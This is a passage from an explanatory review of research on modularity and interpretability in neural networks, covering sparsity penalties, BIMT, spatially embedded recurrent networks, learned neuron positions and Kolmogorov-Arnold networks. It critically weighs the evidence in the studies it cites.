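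However, sparsity can produce functional modules without a wiring-length penalty. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, 2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They silenced one weight at a time to see which calculations it affected, then kept only the quarter of the weights that mattered most to a given calculation. In networks trained with L1, this subset could still largely do its own calculation but did worse on the others.

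Shi and colleagues also scored how much the important weights in each layer specialised in a single calculation. After training, the median score for the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 with no penalty, 0.481 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.883 with an L1 penalty five times as strong, over 30 runs each. The first hidden layer remained largely shared between calculations. An L2 penalty of the same strength produced less specialisation in the deeper layers. Each calculation had its own block of outputs, which encourages weights near the output to specialise, so the effect may be weaker on tasks where all the answers share their outputs. The experiment did not test a length penalty.

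Removing weights after training gives a less encouraging result. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, an image-classification transformer. Because sparsity alone raises Q, Zhang measured how much more modular the model's weights were than shuffled weights of the same sparsity. The gap doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 when 70 per cent of the weights were removed and reached 1.03 at 90 per cent.

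Zhang then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of internal nodes, that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class of image while all other nodes were held at their average activations. On average, this circuit included 15 per cent of the nodes in the original model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models, when the circuits reproduced their models equally well. The pruned models' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models.

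The weights became more modular, but the decisions involved as many parts as before, so a higher Q doesn't necessarily mean a network is more interpretable. This result may not apply to BIMT, which shapes the network while it learns. Zhang notes that language models trained with sparse weights from the start have much smaller circuits than dense ones.

### Do the modules help a program find circuits?

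If BIMT makes networks easier to understand, it should help a program that searches for circuits. Nainani tested this by searching for a circle detector in MNIST networks trained with Liu and colleagues' default settings. The program also searched for a second circuit that detects straight lines, using pairs of digits such as 9 and 4. In the table, the logit difference is the gap between the circuit's outputs and the original network's, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of connections left out of the circuit. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

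| Training | Circles: logit difference | Circles: sparsity | Circles: seconds | Lines: logit difference | Lines: sparsity | Lines: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 95.4 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 | 86.5 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 94.3 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 | 86.1 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.963 | 94.8 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.958 | 86.9 |
| L1 with length weighting | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 0.982 | 94.3 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.981 | 86.5 |
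| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 93.8 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 | 84.5 |

Sparsity is BIMT's clearest advantage. Its circuit for circles keeps 1.4 per cent of the connections, compared with 4.5 per cent for L1, so a reader has about a third as many to examine. Length weighting accounts for nearly all of this reduction, with or without swaps, as it did in Liu and colleagues' pruning test.

BIMT also does better on logit difference for circles, where its interval doesn't overlap with any of the others. For straight lines, BIMT and L1 are practically tied. The measure depends on the size of a network's outputs, so a network with larger outputs can score worse even if its circuit is just as good. Accuracy avoids this problem, and on images of 3s and 8s the BIMT circuit was right 97.04 per cent of the time and the L1 circuit 96.08 per cent. Nainani calls the two results comparable.

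The claim that modularity speeds up the search is the weakest. BIMT shortened the search for circles by 0.6 per cent compared with L1 and by 1.7 per cent compared with no penalty. For straight lines, the reductions were 1.8 and 2.3 per cent. Nainani had written beforehand that relatively similar times would falsify the hypothesis, but then took these differences as support for it. A large speedup was never likely, because the program tests every neuron and the five networks presumably have the same number of neurons. The program would have to skip inactive neurons to benefit from sparsity.

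The confidence intervals come from 50 samples of 500 images each. They reflect variation between images but not between networks, because Nainani trained one network per method. A new seed can change a BIMT network considerably, so retraining all five might change their ranking. The second circuit is also less independent of the first than it seems. A handwritten 9 usually contains a straight stroke and differs from a 4 mainly in having a closed loop, so the program may have searched for loops both times.

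### Time and memory

Liu and colleagues' experiments needed little compute. All of them ran on a laptop processor, most in minutes and none in more than two hours. The relative compute requirements matter more to anyone who plans to train a larger network.

Nainani found that training with swaps took much longer than training without them and used about 1.5 times as much graphics card memory. Calculating the distances added little. In Soligo and colleagues' agents, the whole method lengthened training by 17 per cent, mostly because of the penalty. The results may differ because the agents' hidden layers have only 32 neurons, which leaves few swaps to test, and because the teams used different software. Timing the penalty and the swaps separately would show a user which one to speed up.

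Nainani also lists slower inference as a drawback of BIMT. The trained network took 65.8 seconds to process 500,000 images, compared with 64.7 for L1. But the network doesn't use neuron positions in its calculations, and a user can discard them after training, so this gap of less than 2 per cent probably reflects the code or the timing.

A trained BIMT network could take less compute to run. When modules appeared in Soligo and colleagues' agents, the networks had 89 to 96.5 per cent fewer parameters than those trained without a penalty. To run faster, the software has to skip the missing weights, because multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Removing whole neurons is simpler and makes every later calculation smaller.

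### When modularity improves performance

In their reply to the first reviewer, Liu and colleagues pointed to continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. Ordinary networks tend to forget earlier tasks because they change the weights that encode them. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) tested whether a connection cost reduces this forgetting.

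In one experiment, small evolved networks had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. Four foods appeared in summer and four others in winter over three years, so a network had an advantage if it retained what it had learned the previous summer. In 100 trials, selection depended on performance alone. In another 100, it also favoured networks with fewer connections, regardless of how long those connections were. On a scale where eating everything scores 0.5 and a perfect diet scores 1, the median network scored 0.94 when selection favoured fewer connections and 0.78 when it did not.

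A further experiment linked this gain to memory. At the end of every season, Ellefsen and colleagues erased what the networks had learned. Networks with and without the connection cost then both scored 0.91.

It is less clear that modularity was responsible. With the connection cost, median Q rose only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25, while the number of connections fell from 82 to 35.5. Performance correlated with modularity, but more strongly with sparsity. Ellefsen and colleagues favour modularity as the explanation but say they cannot rule out sparsity. Their networks also had neurons that switched learning on and off elsewhere in the network. Without these neurons, the gain was smaller, with performance at 0.72 with the connection cost and 0.70 without it. Ordinary gradient descent has no such switch, so a BIMT network might not show the same benefit.

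Noise offers another route to useful modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, start from the observation that the firing of real neurons varies more when they are more active. Suppose a neuron has activation h and its noise has a variance of σ²|h|^α. A connection of weight w passes on this noise with a variance of σ²w²|h|^α. Adding this up over all connections and dropping the constant σ² gives a penalty that needs no positions or lengths:

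Σ w²|h|^α

With α = 0, the penalty does not depend on activations and is ordinary L2, which produced no modules. With α = 1 or 2, strong connections from active neurons are penalized more heavily, so keeping unrelated signals apart reduces the penalty. In a task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depends on a single input, networks trained with this penalty developed four separate streams.

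Qian and colleagues then added noise to trained networks and found that those with the new penalty made smaller errors than those with L2, provided they had seen enough training examples for modules to form. Modularity helps because noise in one stream can't reach the output of another. But the penalty was derived from the damage noise does, so it could also make a network robust in other ways.

The second benefit is generalisation. The researchers built networks that process two inputs separately before combining them, and trained them on a bell-shaped function using only points where both inputs had the same sign. These networks usually got the opposite-sign points right, while fully connected networks did much worse on them. The researchers put the modules in by hand, so the experiment shows the value of having the right modules, not of a penalty that has to find them. Built-in modules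 don't always help. *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (2025) reports that sparse networks with such modules can match or beat fully connected ones, but that the advantage reverses at eight layers.

Finding the modules through training is harder. When Qian and colleagues added actual noise to small networks, stronger noise made the networks more modular but also raised their test loss, a trade-off much like BIMT's. The number of examples needed for modules to appear also grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples that lie close together but differ in that input. If covering one input takes m examples, covering D inputs takes roughly D × m^D. With m = 10, two inputs require about 200 examples and four require about 40,000. This estimate assumes a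 network flexible enough to learn any function, and a strong preference for few connections might reduce the number needed.

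## Applying the penalty to recurrent networks and learning the positions

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, its hidden neurons receive the new input and their own activations from the previous step, so the connections among them form loops that let the network remember earlier inputs. Any hidden neuron can connect to any other, so the neurons can lie on a flat sheet, roughly as they do in the cortex. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network to find out whether neurons with the same function would gather in the same place.

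### Twenty tasks on a 20 by 20 grid

The network had 400 hidden neurons spread over a unit square. It learned 20 tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys. It received directions through two rings of 16 input neurons and had to output a direction, in some tasks after a delay. Twenty more inputs indicated the current task, and one indicated when to wait. Many tasks share subtasks, such as remembering a direction, so an efficient network would have one group of neurons for each subtask and reuse it across tasks.

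The length penalty differs from the one in the original BIMT experiments:

λ(Σ|w| + Σ|b| + A Σ d|w|)

The first two sums are a plain L1 penalty on every weight and bias. The last sum covers only the connections between hidden neurons, where d is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. With A = 1, as in the main experiment, the penalty per unit of weight is 1.05 between adjacent neurons and 2.9 between neurons in opposite corners. This favors short connections much less strongly than the original experiments did, where connections across the full width were penalized 5 or 21 times as much as straight ones. The inputs and outputs have no positions, so they cannot determine the layout of the hidden neurons.

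Anyone who reimplements this should check the distance formula, which is printed with a divisor of 400 where the stated coordinates require 20. Dividing by 400 would cap every distance at 0.095 and make the penalty almost the same as L1. The paper's plot shows connections about 0.6 long, so the original code presumably used the right scale.

After training with λ = 0.00001, only about 100 neurons remained in use, mostly near the middle of the grid. Geometry alone favours the middle, because the average distance to other neurons is 0.5 from the centre and 1 from a corner. Weights fell quickly with distance but peaked again around 0.6, which Liu, Khona and colleagues attribute to connections between modules.

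### Measuring anatomical modularity

To test whether neurons with similar functions lay close together, the researchers first needed groups that did not depend on position. For each neuron, they measured how much its activity varied within each task, then put neurons with similar profiles into the same functional cluster. They used two measures of how tightly the clusters sat on the grid:

- The fraction of isolated neurons, meaning those with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours.
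- The average size of a cluster, which has to mean the space it covers, since shuffling the neurons doesn't change how many belong to each cluster.

Lower is better on both measures, but the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 100 active neurons fill a compact block in random order and belong to ten clusters of ten, a neuron inside the block still has a 55 per cent chance of being next to a member of its own cluster. To get a baseline, Liu, Khona and colleagues shuffled the active neurons' positions 10,000 times and recalculated both measures after each shuffle. The BIMT network scored far below its shuffled versions on both. Networks trained with L1 or with no penalty scored within the range of their shuffled versions.

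Those two networks were very unlikely to pass, because nothing in their training depended on position. Their failure shows that the test works, but it doesn't show that they lacked modules. A more informative control would rearrange the L1 network's neurons after training to shorten the wiring. If the network then passed, BIMT's advantage would lie in the layout rather than in the network itself. All 10,000 shuffles also start from one trained network, and the researchers report no repeat training runs for this test. The result rules out a chance arrangement in that network, but it doesn't show how often BIMT would produce a similar one.

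### Do the clusters have anything to do with wiring?

In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* (2022), Khona, Chandra and colleagues had already found a problem with the 20 tasks. A pool of neurons that each connected only to itself learned all 20 faster than a fully connected network and reached the same final performance.

It could do this because the tasks need memory and addition but little else. Ignoring the activation function, a neuron with self-connection w and input b updates its activation h to wh + b. If w is near 1, the neuron adds up everything it has received, and if w is near 0, it keeps only the latest input. Silencing the neurons with small w did not hurt performance, but silencing those with large w reduced it to chance on every task except two that require no memory.

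The neurons in the pool had no connections to each other, but they still divided into 12 functional clusters under the same kind of activity measure that *Growing Brains* later used. These clusters could only reflect similar input weights, so a functional cluster is weak evidence of a circuit.

The anatomical result is stronger evidence, for a reason the researchers do not state. BIMT's penalty falls when connected neurons move closer together, but not when unconnected neurons do. If members of a functional cluster end up as neighbours, they probably have connections that help the network enough to remain despite the penalty.

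Khona and colleagues also built a harder set of 84 tasks. In some, the correct direction depends on how long the delay lasted, and in others the answer has to drift steadily around the ring. Pools of self-connected neurons never got above 50 per cent on this set, even with about six times as many neurons as the easier tasks needed. Liu, Khona and colleagues trained a BIMT network on the 84 tasks with its hidden neurons in a line, and it again scored far outside the range of its shuffled versions. This result is better evidence for anatomical modules than that from the main experiment, because these tasks require the neurons to interact.

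### The comparison with L1

In the two-dimensional layout, BIMT networks had fewer active neurons and less total wiring than L1 networks with the same error. Neuron count is the fairer measure because L1 doesn't penalize wiring length, and reordering an L1 network's neurons could shorten its wiring.

In the other experiments, BIMT only matched L1, both on the 20 tasks with the neurons in a line and on the 84 harder tasks. Liu, Khona and colleagues claim superior performance in their abstract without this qualification. Their results better support the more modest claim that BIMT can add a readable layout without performing worse than L1. This is still better than its results on some of the formula tasks, where its loss was several times higher than L1's.

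Fixing the wiring in advance produces similar results. Khona and colleagues placed 2,500 neurons on a grid and allowed each to connect only to neurons within 10 grid steps. After 10,000 training steps on the 84 tasks, this network scored 81.5 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a fully connected network of the same size and 73 per cent for the best L1 network. But random wiring with the same number of connections did almost as well in most cases, so having fewer connections mattered more than having short ones. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) likewise reports no change in performance when recurrent connections were modular instead of random, with the number of connections held constant.

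### Spatially embedded networks

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published another spatial design in 2023, the spatially embedded recurrent neural network. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, describe the penalty and test it further. The 100 hidden neurons have fixed places in a box of 5 by 5 by 4, and the training cost includes

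γ Σ |w| × d × c

where γ sets the strength, d is the straight-line distance and c is the communicability of the two neurons. Communicability measures how easily a signal can pass between them by any route. It comes from the matrix exponential I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, where M is the table of weights, scaled by each neuron's total connection strength. The entries of M² add up the routes with two steps, those of M³ the routes with three, and so on, with longer routes counting for less. A connection between neurons that many routes already link therefore costs more than an equally long connection between neurons that few routes link.

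BIMT has no such term, and the Cambridge design has no swaps. The Cambridge design also does not penalize a neuron's connection to itself, because that connection has zero length, whereas *Growing Brains* applies the plain L1 penalty to it.

The network had to remember a goal location through a delay and then choose whichever of two options was closer to it. The University of Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* reports that the trained networks had hubs, which are neurons with many connections that pass information across the network. Single neurons also responded to a mixture of things, such as several locations, instead of specialising in one. Both features occur in brains, but mixed responses make the network harder to interpret, much as superposition does.

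Sheeran and colleagues trained many of these networks at increasing penalty strengths and compared them with L1 networks. The spatial networks were more modular and had lower entropy, meaning that a few connections carried most of the total weight. Among the spatial networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy, but modular L1 networks had high entropy. The researchers suggest that many modular arrangements are possible and that the spatial penalty narrows them to a small, predictable set.

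They call the resulting connectivity "readily interpretable", meaning that the constraints explain where the strong weights are. The constraints explain this only weakly. The correlation between a connection's weight and its length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, when length accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in weight. Knowing why a connection is short also doesn't explain what it computes.

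Penalty strength also needs retuning in recurrent networks. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) reports that networks with 100 or more neurons responded differently to strong penalties than networks with 50, and that the best range of penalty strengths depended on network size.

### Letting the neurons move

If training can adjust the neurons' coordinates and distance affects only the penalty, training can minimize the penalty by moving every neuron to the same spot. The 2019 design with drifting neurons needed a second penalty to prevent this. More recent designs instead give distance a role in the computation.

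*Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (Erb, Boccato and colleagues, 2025) removed the table of weights. The size of each weight is 1 divided by the distance between the two neurons, and a learned value for each neuron determines whether its outgoing weights are positive or negative. The network therefore stores only a few numbers per neuron. The researchers trained ordinary perceptrons and spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, on MNIST.

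| Network | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Perceptron accuracy | Spiking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned positions | 2,048 | 10,576 | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Learned weights, similar number of parameters | 14 | 11,140 | 94.3% | 90.3% |
| Learned weights, same number of neurons | 2,048 | 1,628,170 | 97.5% | 95.3% |

With a similar number of parameters, spiking networks performed better with learned positions than with learned weights. Perceptrons performed worse with learned positions, even though the perceptron with learned weights had only 14 hidden neurons. Erb and colleagues suggest that spike timing compensates for the less flexible weights.

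Geometry restricts the weights because distances depend on one another. If two inputs connect to two hidden neurons and three of the four connections have a weight of 1, those three each have length 1. The fourth can then be no longer than 3, so its weight must be at least a third, whereas an ordinary network could set it to zero.

This also limits what a reader can learn from a map of the positions. The map shows the size of every weight more directly than any BIMT graph does, but no finite distance gives a weight of zero, so every neuron influences every neuron in the next layer. Removing the weakest 80 per cent of connections during training barely changed the accuracy but would still leave about 325,000. Erb and colleagues say that their maps help explain the network's decisions, but they didn't test an explanation.

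### Distance as delay

In a brain, distance also determines when a signal arrives. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* builds this into a spiking network with 128 hidden neurons that recognises spoken digits. The delay between two neurons equals the distance between them. Training moves the neurons to improve the timing, and moving one neuron changes all of its delays.

When the weight penalty took distance into account, average modularity over 20 random seeds kept rising as the penalty grew stronger. Without the distance term, modularity peaked at a weaker penalty. However, plain L1 produced higher clustering, which measures how often two neurons connected to the same neuron also connect to each other. Which method looks more modular therefore depends partly on the measure.

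The researchers argue that the neurons don't collapse into one spot because delays are useful. Their experiment doesn't fully test this. They applied the distance cost only when updating the weights, not the positions, so the cost could not directly pull the neurons together.

The researchers found a link between a neuron's position and its function. A simple linear model could predict a hidden neuron's position from its input weights, and inputs for similar sound frequencies connected to nearby parts of the network. But they say the precise roles of the clusters remain unclear, and attribute this to the simplicity of the task.

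Landsmeer, Movahedin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Spiking Neural Networks Enable Efficient and Robust Temporal Computation*, also learned positions that set the delays. Networks with two or three spatial dimensions were the most accurate, and they beat networks in which each delay was a separate parameter. In three dimensions, 300 recurrent neurons need 900 coordinates, compared with 90,000 separate delays. To test whether the geometry itself helped, they let connections bend, so that a delay could be longer than the straight-line distance implied. Accuracy did not visibly change, and they concluded that the benefit came from having fewer parameters.

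Their networks also showed no preference for short wiring. When Landsmeer and colleagues removed the weakest 90 per cent of connections during training, the networks stayed accurate, but the removed connections were of all lengths. In *Space as Time*, removing the longest connections did less harm to networks with learned positions than to networks with free delays. The two tests measure different things, but together they suggest that delays alone don't reliably produce the short, local wiring that a length penalty encourages.

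### Resembling a brain and being readable

Most of these studies aim to explain brains. They show that penalizing distance is enough to produce several features of real nervous systems in simulation. Wiring cost is therefore a plausible cause of those features, but not the only one, since Qian and colleagues' noise penalty produced modules in a network whose neurons had no positions.

Comparing a network with recorded brain activity is a harder test. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks whose 100 neurons represented 100 regions of the left hemisphere. One version had a penalty based on the real distances between regions. They checked how well each network's main patterns of activity accounted for brain scans of 100 adults doing a different memory task.

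Only the networks with brain geometry did better than random patterns, by 5.5 standard deviations on average. Networks with a scrambled but equally smooth geometry reached 3.4. Much of the match therefore comes from neighbouring regions behaving alike, but the brain's actual layout also contributes.

These networks answered 75.9 per cent of trials correctly, compared with 92.0 per cent for unconstrained ones. The drop probably came from the restrictions on where inputs entered and outputs left, not from the geometry, because networks with only those restrictions scored 74.3 per cent. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) found that coordinates measured in mouse cortex gave higher accuracy than an artificial grid on three decision tasks, although starting weights derived from recorded activity helped more.

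A network could match brain scans closely and still be as hard to understand as a brain. Interpretability depends on whether a visible module has a function that a person can identify and test. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) show that wiring can be a poor guide to whether a module has such a function.

The networks had two modules of 25 neurons, and each module received its own handwritten digit. The right answer depended on both digits, but in principle the modules needed to exchange only one bit, whether their digit was odd or even. If a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules is present, the modularity is Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). Q is 0.4 when p is one ninth, or about 69 of 625 connections.

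Even above that level of modularity, the modules specialised only weakly in their own digits. Béna and Goodman confirmed this in three ways, including by disabling a module and measuring the damage. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. It was also stronger when the modules had few neurons or were joined by few connections. This is somewhat encouraging for BIMT, because its penalty removes both neurons and connections.

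In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues showed that neurons with similar activity lie together, but they did not silence a cluster to see which tasks failed. If a cluster handles a subtask such as remembering a direction, silencing it should mainly impair the tasks that need that subtask. The 84-task network would be better for this test because unconnected neurons cannot solve its tasks.

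## Moving from wiring penalties to learned functions on connections

Every neuron in a BIMT network applies the same fixed function σ to its input, so a reader has to recognise x² in an expression such as −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x). In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own learned function of one variable, and the neurons only add their inputs. A connection that squares its input appears as a parabola in a diagram of the network.

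Liu and Tegmark introduced KANs with six colleagues in April 2024, eleven months after the BIMT preprint. The two methods share an aim, and the KAN software now includes BIMT's neuron swaps, but it is less certain whether BIMT led to KANs.

### Structure regression

In July 2023, Liu published the essay *Symbolic Regreesion?*, which presents BIMT as a method for "structure regression". The more familiar symbolic regression aims to find an exact formula for y in terms of the variables x₁, x₂ and so on. Structure regression aims only to find how the variables combine. If y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), it is enough to discover that the two variables contribute separately, even if f₁ and f₂ remain unidentified.

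Liu prefers this goal because a curve drawn at random almost certainly has no formula, and people disagree about what counts as one. A mathematical physicist may accept a hypergeometric function that an engineer finds far too complicated. Scientists can also choose a form in advance and adjust its numbers to fit the data, which is robust but can't reveal anything outside that form. Liu places structure regression between searching for a formula and fitting a chosen form. It also helps when a formula does exist, because someone who knows the structure can search for each piece separately.

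The essay describes BIMT as a reasonable start but "very likely not the ultimate answer". It doesn't propose a successor.

### How KANs began

Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable* (2024) gives the fullest account of the next step. Liu and Tegmark had been trying to make networks more understandable for scientists, without much success. In January 2024, Liu turned to a theorem from the 1950s that researchers had long considered useless for learning, a move the magazine calls an act of desperation. Tegmark at first expected another dead end. Liu spent about a week on prototypes with two layers, as in the theorem, but none did well on the scientific problems he had in mind. Tegmark then suggested adding more layers, and the networks started to show promise.

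This account does not mention BIMT. Neither does AIVO's *AI + Science*, an interview in which Liu traces KANs to the wish to build symbolic structure into neural networks. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) credit the theorem as their inspiration and cite BIMT only among related methods that make networks interpretable through their design or training. The abstract of Liu's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science*, lists KANs, inspired by mathematics, alongside BIMT, inspired by neuroscience. BIMT may well be part of the disappointing work that Quanta describes, but that is an inference.

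The goal had also changed. In 2023 Liu had argued for seeking structure rather than formulas, but formulas became the main attraction of KANs. Tegmark told Quanta Magazine that an interpretable network gives "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt". Liu and his coauthors partly reversed this in *KAN 2.0*, posted in August 2024, which calls the earlier definition of interpretability somewhat narrow. It adds two coarser kinds of explanation, identifying which variables matter and how they group together, and the grouping is effectively structure regression, although the paper doesn't use that term.

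Liu's essay *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) contrasts perceptrons, which combine simple units in complicated ways, with KANs, which have complicated units but combine them simply after pruning. BIMT keeps the perceptron's simple units and is designed to simplify how they are combined. There is a limit to how simple the combinations can become if the network needs two or three neurons to approximate a parabola.

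### A theorem that seemed useless for learning

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded domain, can be written using only addition and continuous functions of one variable. For n variables,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p))

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. With two variables there are ten inner functions φ, which feed five sums, and five outer functions Φ, whose results add up to f.

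Multiplication illustrates how this is possible. Two numbers can be multiplied using addition and squaring, where squaring acts on one number at a time, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

The number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. The theorem appears to offer machine learning a way around this by replacing one function of 100 variables with about 20,000 curves, each of which is easy to learn on its own.

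However, the curves may be jagged, or even fractal, with new detail at every magnification. A program that learns from examples has to guess what a curve does between two data points, and it can infer almost nothing about such a curve from the points alone. A difficult function therefore stays difficult, because its complexity is now in the curves. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio made this objection in 1989 and declared the theorem irrelevant for networks that learn.

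Liu, Wang and colleagues accept that the original construction has this problem. Their answer is to stop insisting on two layers, and to rely on functions in science usually being smooth and made of a few simple steps. One of their examples is

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

which breaks down naturally into squares, then sines, then an exponential. Three layers of smooth curves represent it exactly. The theorem guarantees a two-layer version as well, but its curves may not be smooth.

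In a test on a similar function, a two-layer KAN with nine hidden neurons, the width in the theorem, did much worse than a three-layer KAN with two neurons in each hidden layer, although the first had 45 curves and the second only 14. Earlier attempts to build networks from the theorem mostly used two layers, so the extra depth is the main novelty of KANs.

The old objection still partly applies. Liu, Wang and colleagues concede in their conference slides for *KAN* that a function may have no finite smooth representation even with more layers, and that training may fail to find one even if it exists.

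### Layers of curves

A KAN layer is a table of functions, where a perceptron has a table of weights. The value of neuron j in the next layer is

x′_j = Σ_i φ_{j,i}(x_i)

where φ_{j,i} is the curve on the connection from neuron i to neuron j. The theorem's inner functions form one such layer and its outer functions form another, so making a KAN deeper only means stacking more layers. A list of layer sizes describes the shape. A [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN has four inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer, one in the second, and one output.

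Each curve is the sum of a scaled SiLU function (the fixed curve in BIMT's formula experiments) and a scaled spline. A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The program divides the input range into G intervals and places overlapping bumps along it. The spline is the sum of these bumps, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. With pieces of degree k, there are G + k bumps. The pieces are usually cubic (k = 3), and then each bump covers at most four intervals, so changing one coefficient reshapes only that part of the curve. All the splines start close to zero, so every connection begins training with a curve close to SiLU.

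Because a spline only covers a limited range, the program moves the grid during training to cover the spline's inputs. Well outside the grid, the bumps are all zero and only the SiLU part remains. There is no reason to expect a KAN in this form to be more accurate than a BIMT network on inputs far from its training data.

Storing a curve takes more numbers than storing a weight. For L layers of N neurons each, a KAN has about N²L(G + k) parameters, compared with N²L for a perceptron. With five intervals (G = 5) and cubic pieces (k = 3), each connection has eight spline coefficients, so for the same number of parameters a perceptron can have layers about 2.8 times as wide. KANs make up for this only on tasks where they need far fewer neurons.

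Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the learned curves on the neurons, with ordinary weights on the connections. These networks were much harder to read on the toy formulas where KANs were easy to read. The researchers suspect that the weights leave too much freedom, since many combinations of weights and curves can give the same function. The comparison is preliminary and they made it by eye, but it suggests that learned curves alone aren't enough to make a network legible and that removing the weights matters too.

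### What the approximation bound promises

Suppose that a function has an exact KAN representation in which every curve is smooth enough to differentiate k + 1 times, with continuous results. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that a KAN of the same shape, with splines on G intervals, can then approximate the function to within

C × G^−(k+1)

For cubic splines the exponent is −4, so doubling the number of intervals cuts the bound to a sixteenth. The error in the function's derivatives also shrinks as G grows, but more slowly, because the exponent rises by one with each order of derivative.

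This is attractive because the number of variables doesn't appear in the exponent. An ordinary cubic spline on a grid in n dimensions has an error proportional to N^(−4/n), where N is its number of parameters. With four variables, doubling the parameters halves the error. With 100 variables, it lowers the error by less than 3 per cent. For a KAN of fixed shape, N is roughly proportional to G, so doubling N reduces the error by a factor of about sixteen, however many variables there are.

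Liu, Wang and colleagues describe this as beating the curse of dimensionality, but that holds only under the bound's conditions. The constant C depends on the function and its representation, so it can depend on the number of variables, a question they leave open. The bound also requires that a smooth representation exist. According to their slides, functions that have one are dense among continuous functions, meaning that any continuous function can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one of them. This is of limited help because C can grow as the approximation gets closer. The bound also applies to the best possible splines, not the ones that training finds from a limited set of examples.

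In practice, the error fell more slowly than predicted. The researchers trained a [2, 1, 1] KAN on exp(sin(πx) + y²), which has an exact smooth representation, and the typical error shrank roughly as G⁻³. A few test points had much larger errors than the rest, probably near the edges of the range. With the median squared error instead of the mean, the rate was closer to G⁻⁴.

A finer grid can also make the network worse. The program can refine the grid during training by fitting a finer spline to each existing curve. When Liu, Wang and colleagues did this repeatedly with a [2, 5, 1] KAN, the training error dropped after nearly every refinement, but the test error fell and then rose. The best grid had about 50 intervals, though they had expected the turning point at about 67, where the network's 15 curves have as many parameters as there were training examples (1,000). A [2, 1, 1] KAN has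 only three curves, so the same reasoning puts its turning point at about 333 intervals, and its test error did go lower. Finding a smaller network therefore improves accuracy as well as legibility.

### Removing the curves that don't matter

BIMT shrinks weights, but a KAN has learned curves on its connections instead, so its penalty needs another measure of size. Liu, Wang and colleagues use the average absolute value of a curve's output over the training data. The sum over all the curves is the KAN version of the L1 penalty.

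On its own, this penalty left many duplicate curves. For example, a KAN could have one hidden neuron that holds sin(πx) + y² and an outer curve that turns this sum into the answer. If five copies replaced that neuron, each holding a fifth of the sum and contributing a fifth of the answer, the total size of the curves would be the same, so the L1 penalty would not favour the simpler network.

To remove the duplicates, the researchers add an entropy penalty. If a curve accounts for a share p of its layer's total size, it contributes −p log p. A layer with a single active curve has entropy 0, two equal curves give 0.69, and five equal curves give 1.61. The training loss is then

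ℓ = ℓpred + λ(μ₁ × L1 + μ₂ × entropy)

where both penalties are sums over the layers, and μ₁ and μ₂ are usually 1. There is no term for length. A KAN trained this way has no more reason than an ordinary network to put cooperating neurons side by side.

After training, the program keeps a hidden neuron only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both exceed 0.01 in average size. However, a KAN can shrink all the values in a hidden layer and rescale the next layer's curves to compensate, which lowers the L1 penalty without changing the output. Useful neurons could then fall below the fixed threshold. Measuring the loss again after pruning would show whether their removal hurt the network's performance.

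The drawing shows small curves as faint and large ones as dark, but an active curve isn't necessarily a useful one, because later parts of the network may ignore its output. Lines in BIMT's connectivity graphs have the same weakness. In *KAN 2.0*, Liu and his coauthors replace size with a score that they calculate backwards from the output. Each neuron passes its score to its incoming curves, in proportion to how much each curve's output varies compared with the neuron's total. They tested this on

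y = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²

where all four variables matter equally. The new scores came out equal, while the old measure made x₃ and x₄ look more important.

### From data to a formula

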